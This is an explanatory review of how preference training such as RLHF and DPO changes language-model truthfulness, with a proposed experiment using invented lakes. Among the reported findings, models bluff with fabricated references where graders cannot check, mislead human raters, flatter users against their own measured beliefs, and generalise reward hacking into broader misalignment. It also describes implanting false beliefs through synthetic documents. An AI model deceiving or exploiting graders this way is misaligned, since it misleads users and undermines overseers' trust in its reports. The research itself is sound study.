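# Experimental designs for telling apart accounts of how preference training affects truthfulness

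## Preference training and why a before-and-after score cannot explain its effect

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Graders compare possible answers, and further training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. A grader may be a person, a reward model that imitates people, another AI system acting as judge, or a program that checks results. Graders often prefer true answers to false ones, but they also tend to prefer answers that are confident, polite or agreeable, and they cannot check many claims. Preference training can therefore make a model's statements more accurate or less accurate, and researchers have reported both. Explaining either result requires an experiment designed to do so, because several different changes in a model would produce the same change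 in its truthfulness score.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the actual next word throughout a very large body of text. The resulting model, called a base model, has learned many facts along with the errors and legends that people write down. It will continue any text, whether or not the continuation is a helpful answer.

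Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate demonstrations of good answers. It minimises −log π(y | x), averaged over the examples, where x is a prompt, y is the demonstrated answer and π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that answer. The model gets no signal that one answer is better than another.

Preference training adds that signal. Its data are pairs: for a prompt x, an answer A that the grader chose and an answer B that the grader rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which gives every answer a number r, on the assumption that

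P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

An answer whose reward is one unit higher than another's thus has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The language model then writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. PPO maximises the reward minus a penalty, β·log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], where π₀ is the checkpoint (the saved copy of the model) from the end of SFT. A larger β keeps the model closer to that checkpoint.

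Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It minimises

−log σ(β·[log(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x))]),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, the chosen answer should gain probability relative to the rejected one, with both gains measured from the SFT checkpoint. DPO generates no fresh answers during training, which, as the overview *Large Language Models* (2026) points out, saves work that PPO requires. It also means that training cannot stumble on new answers that happen to fool the grader. Any misleading answer that DPO reinforces was in the data already.

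### Truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and calibration

Truthfulness is how closely a model's statements match the facts, and honesty is how closely they match what the model represents as true. Experimenters cannot observe what a model represents as true directly, so they must specify a test for it, such as a neutral question or a probe (a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations). The result is a measured belief under that test.

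Suppose one model learned in pre-training the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, and affirms it however the question is worded. Its statement is false but honest. A second model calls the claim a myth when asked neutrally, but when a user proudly describes a course for unlocking the other nine tenths, it agrees and congratulates the user. That statement is also false, but it is dishonest. A benchmark that contains only the user's version of the question marks both models wrong and gives them the same score. The models need different remedies because only the first lacks the fact.

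*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model received information about a state of affairs (positive, negative or unknown) and then made an explicit claim. The association between the information and the claim, measured by Cramér's V on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of −0.334 to −0.278. The model's beliefs, as estimated from multiple-choice questions, changed less than its claims. This looks like the flatterer's pattern, but multiple-choice answers are also model outputs, so they give only partial evidence of the model's internal beliefs.

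Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and it can move in the opposite direction from truthfulness when the model is free to say that it does not know. *TruthRL* (2025) scores a correct answer as 1, an admission of ignorance as 0 and a false answer as −1. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a model that answers all of them and gets 50 right has an accuracy of 50%, a false-claim rate of 50% and a total score of 0. A model that answers 60, gets 45 right and declines the other 40 has a lower accuracy of 45%, but its false-claim rate is 15% and its score is 30.

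A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the statements it makes with 70% confidence are true. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very accurate. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that models tend to be overconfident after post-training (all the stages after pre-training) compared with their base models. Training could therefore leave every answer unchanged and still make the model's stated confidence a less reliable guide to whether its answers are true.

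### The TruthfulQA result

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) was an early attempt to track scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions about common misconceptions, through the stages of training. The first version used models from the open Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The peer-reviewed version (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) dropped the smallest models and used Pythia at 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, plus Llama-7B. The training data were about 100,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic had released to represent helpfulness and harmlessness. SFT came first, and PPO and DPO then started separately from the same SFT checkpoint. For each test question, the model saw four or five candidate answers and had to repeat the correct one.

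Accuracy fell by 25%, averaged over the four models and the two algorithms. Li and colleagues do not specify whether this means a quarter of the original score or 25 percentage points, but their other figures make the first reading very probable. On a test of recognising immoral actions, the error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. They call this a 31% improvement, which is correct as a proportion of the original rate, whereas the average drop in percentage points was 17.5. They also report that a bias index rose by 150% on a scale that stops at 1, which again suggests a relative change. On this reading, a model that began at 40% accuracy would have ended near 30%, not 15%.

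Most of the fall came at the SFT stage, before any training on comparisons. The table takes the accuracies from the first version of the paper, since the published version shows them in a chart. It also includes later results from Tülu 3, an openly documented set of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) used a different scoring rule, based on the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, so scores can be compared only within a row.

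| Model | Source | Base model | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | Li and colleagues | 36.8 | 13.8 | 10.2 (PPO) |
| Pythia 6.9B | Li and colleagues | 37.9 | 25.6 | 24.2 (PPO) |
| Tülu 3 8B | Lambert and colleagues | not reported | 46.8 | 56.1 (DPO) |
| Tülu 3 70B | Lambert and colleagues | not reported | 55.7 | 67.9 (DPO) |

SFT accounts for 23.0 of the 26.6 points that Pythia 2.8B loses between the base model and the PPO model, and for 12.3 of the 13.7 points that Pythia 6.9B loses. Someone who measured only the base and PPO models would attribute this loss to RLHF, although most of it occurred during SFT, before RLHF began.

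The choice of demonstrations complicates this reading. They were the chosen answers from the preference data, so SFT already reflected the graders' preferences, even though it did not use the rejected answers or optimise a reward. If the chosen answers contained errors that graders had missed, imitation alone would have passed them on.

In Tülu 3, the score rises at the preference stage by 9.3 points in the smaller model and 12.2 in the larger. This does not refute the Pythia result, since the base models, data and scoring all differ. Lambert and colleagues also tracked TruthfulQA while choosing their data and methods, so a rise on it is less surprising than a rise on an unseen test would be. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) offers a closer comparison. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.472 on TruthfulQA after standard DPO and 0.585 after a variant of DPO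 that accounts for whether each answer is factual. Preference training seems to have no fixed effect on this benchmark, and the direction depends at least on which answers the preferences reward.

### The demonstration-only control

Write S for a model's score. The change that a before-and-after study reports is then a sum:

S(preference) − S(base) = [S(SFT) − S(base)] + [S(preference) − S(SFT)].

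Only the second bracket measures the change during the preference stage, and computing it requires a checkpoint from the end of SFT. In the Pythia case, the first bracket is large and the second is small. The opposite can also happen, or the brackets can have opposite signs and cancel.

Even the second bracket mixes the effect of comparing answers with the effect of further training. Preference training gives a model thousands more updates, on particular prompts and in a particular style, and some of the change would have come from those updates without any comparisons. A demonstration-only arm separates the two effects. The experimenter copies the SFT checkpoint and continues plain imitation of the chosen answers, with the same prompts and the same number of updates as the preference arm. The final difference between the two arms estimates what the comparisons added. The match is looser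 with PPO, because the model trains on its own fresh answers. A better control for PPO might imitate unselected samples from the SFT checkpoint, so that both arms train on text the model generated and only one of them has a reward.

Checkpoints between the stages, and at intervals within the preference stage, guard against crediting preference training with changes that SFT had already produced. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models summarise documents whose claims they disagree with. Its measure is the rate of faithful summaries for documents that agree with the model minus the rate for documents that conflict with it, so it measures faithfulness to a source and does not directly measure truth. In the released Tülu 3 70B checkpoints, this gap is 4.2 points after SFT and 31.2 after DPO, about seven times as large. In a run that Zahraei and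 colleagues controlled themselves, SFT contributed 9.7 points and DPO added 12.1. DPO was still the larger stage, but SFT had already produced over 40% of the final gap.

They also note that adding checkpoints cannot show whether a change at the DPO stage comes from the algorithm or from the preference data. Telling these apart requires training several algorithms on identical data from the same starting point. The starting point also matters for interpreting the first version of the Pythia study, in which the DPO models scored 34.1 and 30.5, well above the SFT models. Without knowing which model DPO training started from, a reader cannot tell whether DPO repaired the damage done by SFT or the DPO models never had that damage.

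### Other causes of a changed score

Preference training can lower a model's performance on unrelated tasks, which researchers call an alignment tax. A model that has lost some of its knowledge will give more false answers even if its honesty hasn't changed and the grader makes no errors. *Large Language Models* summarises work in which mixing pre-training updates into the preference stage reduced such losses. An experiment on truthfulness should still include plain factual questions that create no incentive to answer falsely, so that a general loss of knowledge can be measured separately.

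Answer format probably explains part of the Pythia result. The smallest model in the first version, with 70 million parameters, scored 4.4% as a base model and 0.0% after SFT. Blind guessing among five options would give about 20%, so false beliefs can hardly explain a score of zero over 817 questions. The model had most likely stopped repeating any of the options. Li and colleagues later set a minimum of 1.4 billion parameters because smaller models did not keep to the required formats. They report that the remaining base models followed the TruthfulQA format in 91.8% to 100% of cases, but give no such figure for the trained models. Pythia 2.8B scored 10.2% after PPO, still far below chance. Their sample output illustrates the problem, with the model writing the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one.

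Refusals can move a score in either direction. A model that learns to decline doubtful questions makes fewer false claims, so its truthfulness score rises on open-ended questions even if training added no knowledge. On a multiple-choice test, the same refusal counts as an error. Reporting correct answers, false answers and refusals separately removes the ambiguity and takes little extra work.

TruthfulQA scores can rise for reasons other than truthfulness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested the newer two-option version of the benchmark with a classifier that sees six surface features of an answer, such as its length and its use of negation and hedging, but never sees the question. The classifier picks the correct answer 68.9% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is a particular problem for before-and-after comparisons because preference training is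 known to change style, so a model that has learned to favor cautious, negative phrasing could score higher without becoming more truthful. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also reports signs of contamination, meaning that TruthfulQA questions have leaked into training data, so a higher score may reflect memorization.

### Three accounts of the remaining effect

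Even after an experimenter has dealt with all of these causes, the preference arm may still make more or fewer false statements than the demonstration-only arm. Three accounts could explain the difference.

According to the persona-selection account, preference training changes which character the model plays, out of those it learned in pre-training, and truthfulness changes because some characters are more careful with the truth than others. According to the rater-verifiability drift account, truthfulness falls on questions where graders miss errors and stays the same or rises where they catch them. According to the output-only account, training changes what the model says but leaves its internal distinction between true and false intact.

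## What each account says and predicts

### Persona selection

A language model needs some picture of what a writer knows, what they want and how they talk in order to continue a politician's speech or an argument on a web forum. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pre-training therefore teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas. A chat system gives the model a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" to continue, and on this account the Assistant is one more character whose lines the model predicts. Later training refines the character, but the model is still predicting its lines.

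To predict the effect of training on a prompt x and answer y, Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would say y in response to x. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character, even in conversations unrelated to x. They use this rule to explain, among other things, emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general.

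The rule can be written as an update on evidence. If P(k) is the weight that the model gives to character k before training, the weight after one example is

P(k | x, y) ∝ P(k) · P(y | x, k).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 75% of its weight to a careful character and 25% to a bluffer. The bluffer would give a confident answer with a fabricated reference with probability 0.5, and the careful character with probability 0.1. Training on that answer lowers the odds in favour of the careful character from 3 to 1 to 0.6 to 1, a weight of 37.5%. If the training answer is instead an admission of ignorance, which the careful character would give with probability 0.6 and the bluffer with probability 0.1, the odds rise to 18 to 1, a weight of about 95%. Under this account, truthfulness can therefore improve or decline, depending on which character is more likely to give the rewarded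 answers. Marks and colleagues consider the literal version, in which fine-tuning does nothing except condition on evidence, somewhat too strong for the data, so the formula is better for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

Applying this account to preference training and truthfulness is an inference. The closest case that Marks and colleagues discuss is a model told to keep its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) confidential. If a user asks about the prompt, the model can answer as though it did not know, or it can reply that it cannot say. Both answers keep the prompt confidential, but the first is untrue. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the first answer would make the Assistant more willing to lie.

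Applying this account to preference training takes two further steps. First, preference data contain a chosen and a rejected answer, so the evidence about the speaker is presumably in the difference between them. Second, a rewarded falsehood may be an error rather than a lie, and training on an error that the model represents as true need not make the Assistant less honest. The experimenter therefore has to measure, before training, whether the model represents the rewarded falsehoods as false.

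Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, had already tested a related idea with supervised fine-tuning. They trained Alpaca, an instruction-following model, on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164, which were factually unrelated to the training questions. According to an automatic judge, the share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4%. Training on false answers lowered it to 9.8%. Training on the same amount of ordinary trivia lowered it to 24.4%, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

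A learned style might explain higher scores on TruthfulQA, since Joshi and colleagues note that "no" is often the correct answer there. On 83 questions from a different set of misconceptions, human judges scored the untrained model at 54.2% and the truthfully trained one at 59.4%, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points. The model trained on falsehoods scored 30.7%. The spillover from training on falsehoods therefore also appears on a second benchmark, but the spillover from truthful training is much less certain.

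Persona selection is also flexible enough to be hard to refute. Marks and colleagues describe a possible "router", learned in post-training, that determines when the model switches from one character to another. A router that selected a careful character where graders could check answers and a bluffer elsewhere would produce the same pattern that rater-verifiability drift predicts. To test one account against the other, the experimenter must state before training which character the rewarded answers suggest and how widely it should appear. In *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the work, Anthropic also expresses doubt about how complete the explanation is and whether it will still hold as post-training grows longer and more intensive.

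### Rater-verifiability drift

The drift account starts with how answers are graded. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three scores the same answer can receive. Correctness is what experts with unlimited time would decide. The human rating comes from someone with a few minutes, who may miss a subtle error or approve an answer because it is long, assertive or flattering. The training reward usually comes from a reward model, which inherits the raters' weaknesses and can add its own errors.

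Training pushes up only the last of these scores. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of a solvent and a reference to support it. The grader looks up the temperature, which takes seconds, but does not track down the reference. An answer with a wrong temperature therefore loses the comparison, while one with an invented reference looks better supported and often wins. After many such comparisons, the model should give more accurate temperatures and less accurate references. In its strongest form, the account predicts this split within a single model.

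Checkability has to be measured for the grader that supplies the reward. If a reward model does the scoring, a person's ability to spot an error matters only as far as the reward model has learned it, so an experimenter who trains against a reward model but measures how well people detect errors may be measuring the wrong grader. A model can exploit a quirk of the reward model that any person would notice and reject, but errors that people also miss are more harmful. Wen and colleagues found that people approved more of a model's wrong answers after RLHF than before.

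### When a claim pays better than a hedge

A small model makes the drift account more exact. All its numbers are invented. On each question the language model can make a claim or hedge. A claim pays 1 unless the grader catches it as false, in which case it pays −c. Hedging pays h. The language model gives the claim probability q of being true, and the grader catches a false claim with probability d, the checkability of the question. The expected pay for claiming is

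q + (1 − q)[(1 − d) − dc] = 1 − (1 − q)d(1 + c),

so claiming beats hedging when

(1 − q)d(1 + c) < 1 − h.

With q = 0.3, c = 1 and h = 0.4, claiming and hedging have the same average reward at d = 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. At d = 0.8, a claim has an average reward of −0.12, so hedging is better. At d = 0.2, the average is 0.72, so training favours the claim even though the model assigns it a 70% chance of being false. The model does not need to calculate this, because reinforcement learning makes the response with the higher reward more probable whether or not the model represents the rewards.

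In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse the case where the grader catches every error (d = 1) and hedging earns nothing (h = 0). They propose a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds t. The inequality above gives the same threshold. With no penalty, a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The incentive to guess is stronger when the grader misses some errors, because some wrong answers then earn full marks.

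Real questions differ in q, so the next table spreads q evenly between 0 and 1. It keeps c = 1 and h = 0.4 and assumes that the model is calibrated.

| Checkability (d) | Claiming pays when q is above | Questions hedged | False-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 70% | 4.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 25% | 28.1% |
| 0.3 or less | 0 | 0% | 50.0% |

The sharp switch for a single question becomes a gradual curve for the whole set. The curve is flat below d = 0.3 because every claim already scores higher than hedging. An experimenter who compared d = 0.05 with d = 0.25 would find no difference and might wrongly reject the drift account. It seems worth running a pilot to find where the curve bends before choosing the levels of d.

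The reward for hedging, h, also moves the curve. Raising h from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the switching point for the q = 0.3 question from 0.43 to 0.21. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in real training, where changing the reward for "I don't know" shifted the balance between accuracy and wrong answers. An experiment on checkability should therefore hold h fixed, which is difficult when human graders decide for themselves how much to reward a hedge.

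The calculation also assumes that the model can distinguish checkable questions from uncheckable ones. Suppose half the questions have d = 0.9, half have d = 0.1, and q is 0.3 for all of them. If some cue, such as the topic, separates the two halves, training should produce hedges on the first half and claims on the second. Without such a cue, only the average d matters. Here it is 0.5, which is above the switching point, so the model should learn to hedge everywhere. If the average were 0.4, the model should learn to claim everywhere, including on questions that graders check well. Drift can therefore cause spillover without any change of character, and an experiment can show the split only if the model has a usable cue.

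Finally, checkability (d) may change during training. If the model learns to write errors that are harder to spot, d will fall, and estimates based on its starting value will understate the reward that later false claims received.

### Output-only change

In the strict form of the third account, preference training does not change the part of the model that separates true from false. It changes only how the model gets from that distinction to words. (Something inside the model must still change, since a model with different parameters and different outputs must have computed something differently.) The strict form predicts that a frozen probe, which the experimenter fits before training and applies unchanged afterwards, should work as well as it did before.

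The weak form requires only that true and false statements remain distinguishable inside the model. The encoding may rotate or shift, so a frozen probe could fail while a probe refit on the trained model succeeds. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found a large rotation in a version of Llama 3.3 70B that they had made emergently misaligned. The directions that separated true from false before and after training had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, an angle of roughly 55 degrees.

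*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) gives some support to the weak form. DPO against sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) cut the behaviour from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B-IT. But transfer between probes for sycophancy and for lying changed by less than 0.026 on AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the internal link between these two kinds of false statement hardly changed. The training pushed these models towards the truth, and the result may not carry over to training that rewards falsehoods. Stable transfer between two probes is also only indirect evidence that true and false claims in general remain distinguishable inside the model.

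### Cause and location

Persona selection and rater-verifiability drift are accounts of why truthfulness changes, while output-only change concerns where in the model the change occurs. Output-only change can be true alongside either of the others, so finding that a model still separates true from false internally does not count against persona selection or drift.

An account can name a persona as the cause and still locate the change only in the model's output. Joshi and colleagues trained a small four-layer model on arithmetic written by simulated agents, some of whom usually used the correct meaning of an operator and some an incorrect one. They fitted probes to the model's activations just before it gave an answer. One probe recovered the correct answer in 92% to 100% of cases and another recovered the incorrect answer in 79% to 96%, whichever agent was speaking. Control probes for an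 unrelated answer were accurate in less than 50% of cases. The model appears to have computed both answers and output the one that matched the speaker. However, this toy model was given an explicit label for each agent, while a large model has to infer the speaker from the text.

A failure caused by incentives can have the same location. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained models with a reward for a verdict that no checker could confirm. In one of their logic tasks, the model's honesty collapsed, but a probe fitted before the training could still detect the truth.

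Persona changes can also affect a model's internal representations. Sturgeon and colleagues scored false statements on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on answers in the voice of historical figures, falsehoods that those figures would have believed moved up by only 0.05. More thorough character training, which includes a DPO stage, moved them by 0.12. Emergent misalignment moved false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities by 0.28. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that lying personas reversed the true–false separation in an internal readout of Gemma-3-27B, with smaller effects in a Qwen model. Since that work is about preferences, the readout may track something other than truth. These results suggest that persona selection makes no single prediction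 about probes.

Drift could also change the model's beliefs, although the calculation above does not require it. In that calculation, training changes which response wins while q, the model's belief in the claim, stays the same. If repeated reward for a claim also raised q, the model would keep making the same false statement, but as an honest error. Only a measure of belief before and after training, reported with the test used, can tell these cases apart.

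The two causes can also work together. Weak checking may first reward bluffs, and the bluffs may then act as evidence that the Assistant is a bluffer, which would spread the habit to questions that graders do check. *Machine Bullshit* shows how hard the causes are to separate afterwards. In its simulated shop, an assistant trained for immediate user satisfaction advised shoppers who could see only the prices of products. *Machine Bullshit* reports that false claims that a product had a desired feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the assistant lacked the information, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when it had been told that the feature was absent or undesirable. Drift explains this, because shoppers could not check the features, but so does a shift towards the character of an eager salesperson. A proposed follow-up would ask the same assistant about prices. Drift predicts accurate answers, while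 a thoroughly dishonest salesperson might distort those too.

### The predictions side by side

The table takes the case in which truthfulness has fallen after preference training. "Silent" means that the account, taken alone, makes no prediction.

| Test | Persona selection | Rater-verifiability drift | Output-only change | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable and uncheckable facts | False claims rise on both | False claims rise on uncheckable facts and hold or fall on checkable ones | Silent | On uncheckable facts only |
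| Graded checkability | The overall rate follows what the rewarded answers imply about the speaker | False claims fall as d rises, most clearly around the switching point | Silent | Both causes, if lower d means that more falsehoods win |
| Reframed training prompts | Less spillover when the prompt makes the false answer innocent | Little change if rewards and checking stay the same | Silent | None |
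| Held-out unverifiable domain | False claims rise, in keeping with the new character | False claims rise if the domain shares cues with uncheckable training questions | Silent | Both causes, if the cues are shared |
| Frozen probe | Silent | Silent | Strict form: works as before. Weak form: may fail, but a refit probe works | None |
| Recovery of the truth by prompting | A prompt that evokes a more careful character helps | A prompt that signals checking helps, if the model has learned that cue | Some prompt should probably help | All three, loosely |
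| Result that counts most against it | Opposite movements on checkable and uncheckable facts, with no sign of two characters | No effect of d across the switching point, with a usable cue and all else fixed | Refit probes at chance on facts that the model knew before training | |

Comparing checkable with uncheckable facts within the same model separates the two causes best. Comparing whole models trained at different levels of d is less informative. Weaker checking lets more false answers win, and those answers are also evidence for a less truthful character, so both causes predict a higher overall rate of false answers.

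Reframing instead holds the answers and rewards fixed and changes what the answers imply. For example, a prompt might explicitly ask for an invented reference, so that supplying one shows obedience rather than dishonesty. Inoculation prompting, which Marks and colleagues cite as evidence for their account, uses this idea. A reduction in spillover would favour persona selection, but the model might simply have learned to invent references when it sees the added words. A control prompt of similar length with an irrelevant request would help rule that out.

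Recovering the truth by prompting is a weak test because success is compatible with all three accounts. More specific prompts are more useful. Adding a note that an expert will verify every reference provides evidence about drift. To test persona selection, the experimenter can remove the Assistant by placing the question in an encyclopedia entry, since Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models usually continue text outside the dialogue format much as base models do. They also found exceptions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's side of a dialogue in which a coin toss would decide between two tasks, it produced the outcome for its preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The trained character can apparently influence text that is not its own, so failing to recover the truth in an encyclopedia entry would be only weak evidence against persona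 selection.

Failed prompts are weaker evidence against output-only change than failed probes, because training may have suppressed the true answer under every wording the experimenter tried. A refit probe that performs at chance would be stronger evidence, but only if the model could separate the tested facts from falsehoods before training and the same fitting procedure still works on facts that training should not have affected.

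## Making facts with known truth and comparing statements with measured belief

An experiment on checkability needs some questions that graders can check and some that they cannot. If the questions use real facts, the checkable ones also tend to be better known. The boiling point of water is famous, easy to learn and easy to look up, while the year in which a village school gained its second classroom is obscure and hard to find. If a model answers checkable questions well and uncheckable ones badly after preference training, it may have learned to bluff where graders miss errors, or it may know less about obscure facts. In the claim-or-hedge calculation, the chance q that a claim is true and the checkability d would rise and fall together, which is hard to correct for afterwards.

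Invented facts let the experimenter control separately how often the model reads each fact, how plausible the fact is, and whether the grader can check it. There are also no popular myths about them, and they have not already leaked into the training data from a benchmark.

### Inventing, teaching and assigning the facts

The design below is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. The experimenter makes up 480 lakes, gives each a name that returns no search results, and draws its main sport fish at random from eight species. The name therefore gives no information about the fish, and a blind guess is right one time in eight.

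A language model then writes documents about 320 of the lakes, such as angling newsletters, water surveys, council minutes and travel articles. These mention the fish in different words and for different reasons. The experimenter mixes the documents with ordinary web text and trains the model being tested to predict them, as in pre-training. Researchers call this synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The other 160 lakes appear in no document, so any definite answer about them is unsupported and counts as fabrication. The experimenter uses questions about the taught lakes to measure how often the model departs from something it could have reported.

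Before preference training, the experimenter asks the model about each lake it was taught about, using several neutral wordings. Suppose the model names the right fish every time for 256 of the 320 lakes. The main comparison uses only those 256, and the experimenter reports the other 64 separately.

The experimenter then randomly selects half of the 256 lakes, and half of the 160 untaught ones, to be checkable, which means that the grader has a reference sheet for them. Each question includes a register letter that shows the model which half the lake belongs to, and a second training run swaps the letters to control for any effect of the letter itself. The experimenter also uses only half of each group in preference training and reserves the other half for testing. Without this split, the grader's corrections would teach the model the answers to the checkable test questions.

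The prompt must also give the model a reason to say something false. In this example, an angler writes that he has booked a week at a lake to fish for char and asks whether he chose well. Either the lake has a different fish, or the model's training data contained nothing about the lake. The table compares the preference-trained and demonstration-only arms by the number of replies that wrongly confirm the char or make another unsupported claim about the fish.

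| Test lakes | Number | False claims, demonstration-only arm | False claims, preference arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught, checkable | 64 | 6 | 4 |
| Taught, uncheckable | 64 | 7 | 31 |
| Untaught, checkable | 40 | 12 | 6 |
| Untaught, uncheckable | 40 | 13 | 33 |

On taught lakes, preference training raises the false-claim rate by 37.5 percentage points where the grader cannot check and lowers it by 3.1 points where the grader can. Because the checkable lakes were chosen at random, differences in fame or difficulty are unlikely to explain this gap of about 41 points. Sampling each question twenty times would make the rate for each lake more precise, but there would still be only 64 lakes in each group. The experimenter would also need several training runs, because two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different models.

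The experimenter then asks the neutral question again about the 31 taught lakes for which the trained model made false claims. If the model names the right fish for 27 of them, its false claims about those 27 lakes contradict its belief as measured by that question. For the other four, the model may have forgotten the fish or come to believe its own claim.

### Shallow recall and facts that look like fiction

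A correct answer to a direct question is weak evidence that a model has absorbed a fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used more demanding tests. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages for each. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when they usually use 350°F. The researchers then checked whether the model used the fact in tasks that did not mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and used a second model to argue against the fact over four turns.

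Most of the plausible facts survived these tests, but claims that contradicted basic science held up less well. A model trained on a false inverse-cube law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it. The presence of an ordinary fish in an invented lake should be among the easier facts to implant, since it contradicts nothing in the model's training data.

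Plausibility caused a different problem with events that happened after the model's training data ended. The untrained model already leaned towards many of the implanted versions, because the real events were surprising and their denials sounded more likely. Drawing the fish from eight equally plausible species avoids this problem. The untrained model also refused to answer about half of the open-ended questions on those events, compared with 20% for the trained model, and Slocum and colleagues scored only the answers given. The recall test therefore needs a separate column for refusals.

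The number of documents a fact needs probably depends on how simple the fact is. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, working notes from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, recommends about 9,600 documents averaging 2,100 tokens (words or word fragments) for a standard run. Spread over 320 lakes, that would be 30 per lake, and a pilot would have to test whether 30 are enough.

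*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* also describes models that recall a fact when asked directly but do not use it in a task. In an experiment on honesty, this could make a failure of recall look like a lie. The model might not recall the fish when replying to the angler's message and guess wrong, then name the right fish when asked the neutral question. A useful control is a message from the same angler, in the same style, that expresses no hope about the fish. If the model gets that one right and the hopeful version wrong, failed recall is a much less likely explanation. Apollo's researchers also improved recall by writing documents closer to the test situation, which here would mean including some letters from anglers.

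A model may also learn an implanted fact as fiction. Slocum and colleagues found that a classifier that could tell implanted facts from genuine ones relied partly on internal features associated with hypothetical scenarios. They note that this does not necessarily show disbelief, because their synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the classifier may have detected that difference. For the lakes, it would make sense to write the documents in a flat, routine tone and to ask the model directly whether each lake exists. A model that takes a lake to be fictional may treat a false answer about it as harmless invention, and that answer would be weak evidence of how the model treats real facts.

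Even a belief that passes these tests may not affect later training as expected. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting faults in a task's checks instead of solving it) as acceptable. The model endorsed this view in direct questions, related tasks and debates. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding problems with exploitable tests. They expected it to learn to hack without becoming more broadly misaligned, because it saw hacking as acceptable. Instead, its misalignment scores were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Stating the same view in a prompt during training did prevent the broader misalignment.

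In another experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances steered later learning as intended. Jose and Stastny suggest that document training can create new associations but is less effective at overriding existing ones. This is encouraging for invented lakes, which are new to the model, although results for views about acceptable conduct may not carry over to facts about fish. Either way, the experimenter should repeat the recall tests after preference training.

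### Leakage from new facts

Teaching new facts can itself make a model less truthful. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) sorted training examples by whether the model already knew the fact, then trained it on mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts slowly and became more prone to hallucination as it learned them.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier findings that suggest two possible mechanisms. A fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses in its unfamiliar training examples. Newly learned answers also become more probable in unrelated contexts. A model trained on thousands of documents about fish might therefore name char when asked about an untaught lake, or even about a real one. Both arms start from the same taught model, so comparing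 them removes much of this effect. Testing the model on untaught lakes and ordinary trivia, before and after it is trained on the documents, would measure the effect.

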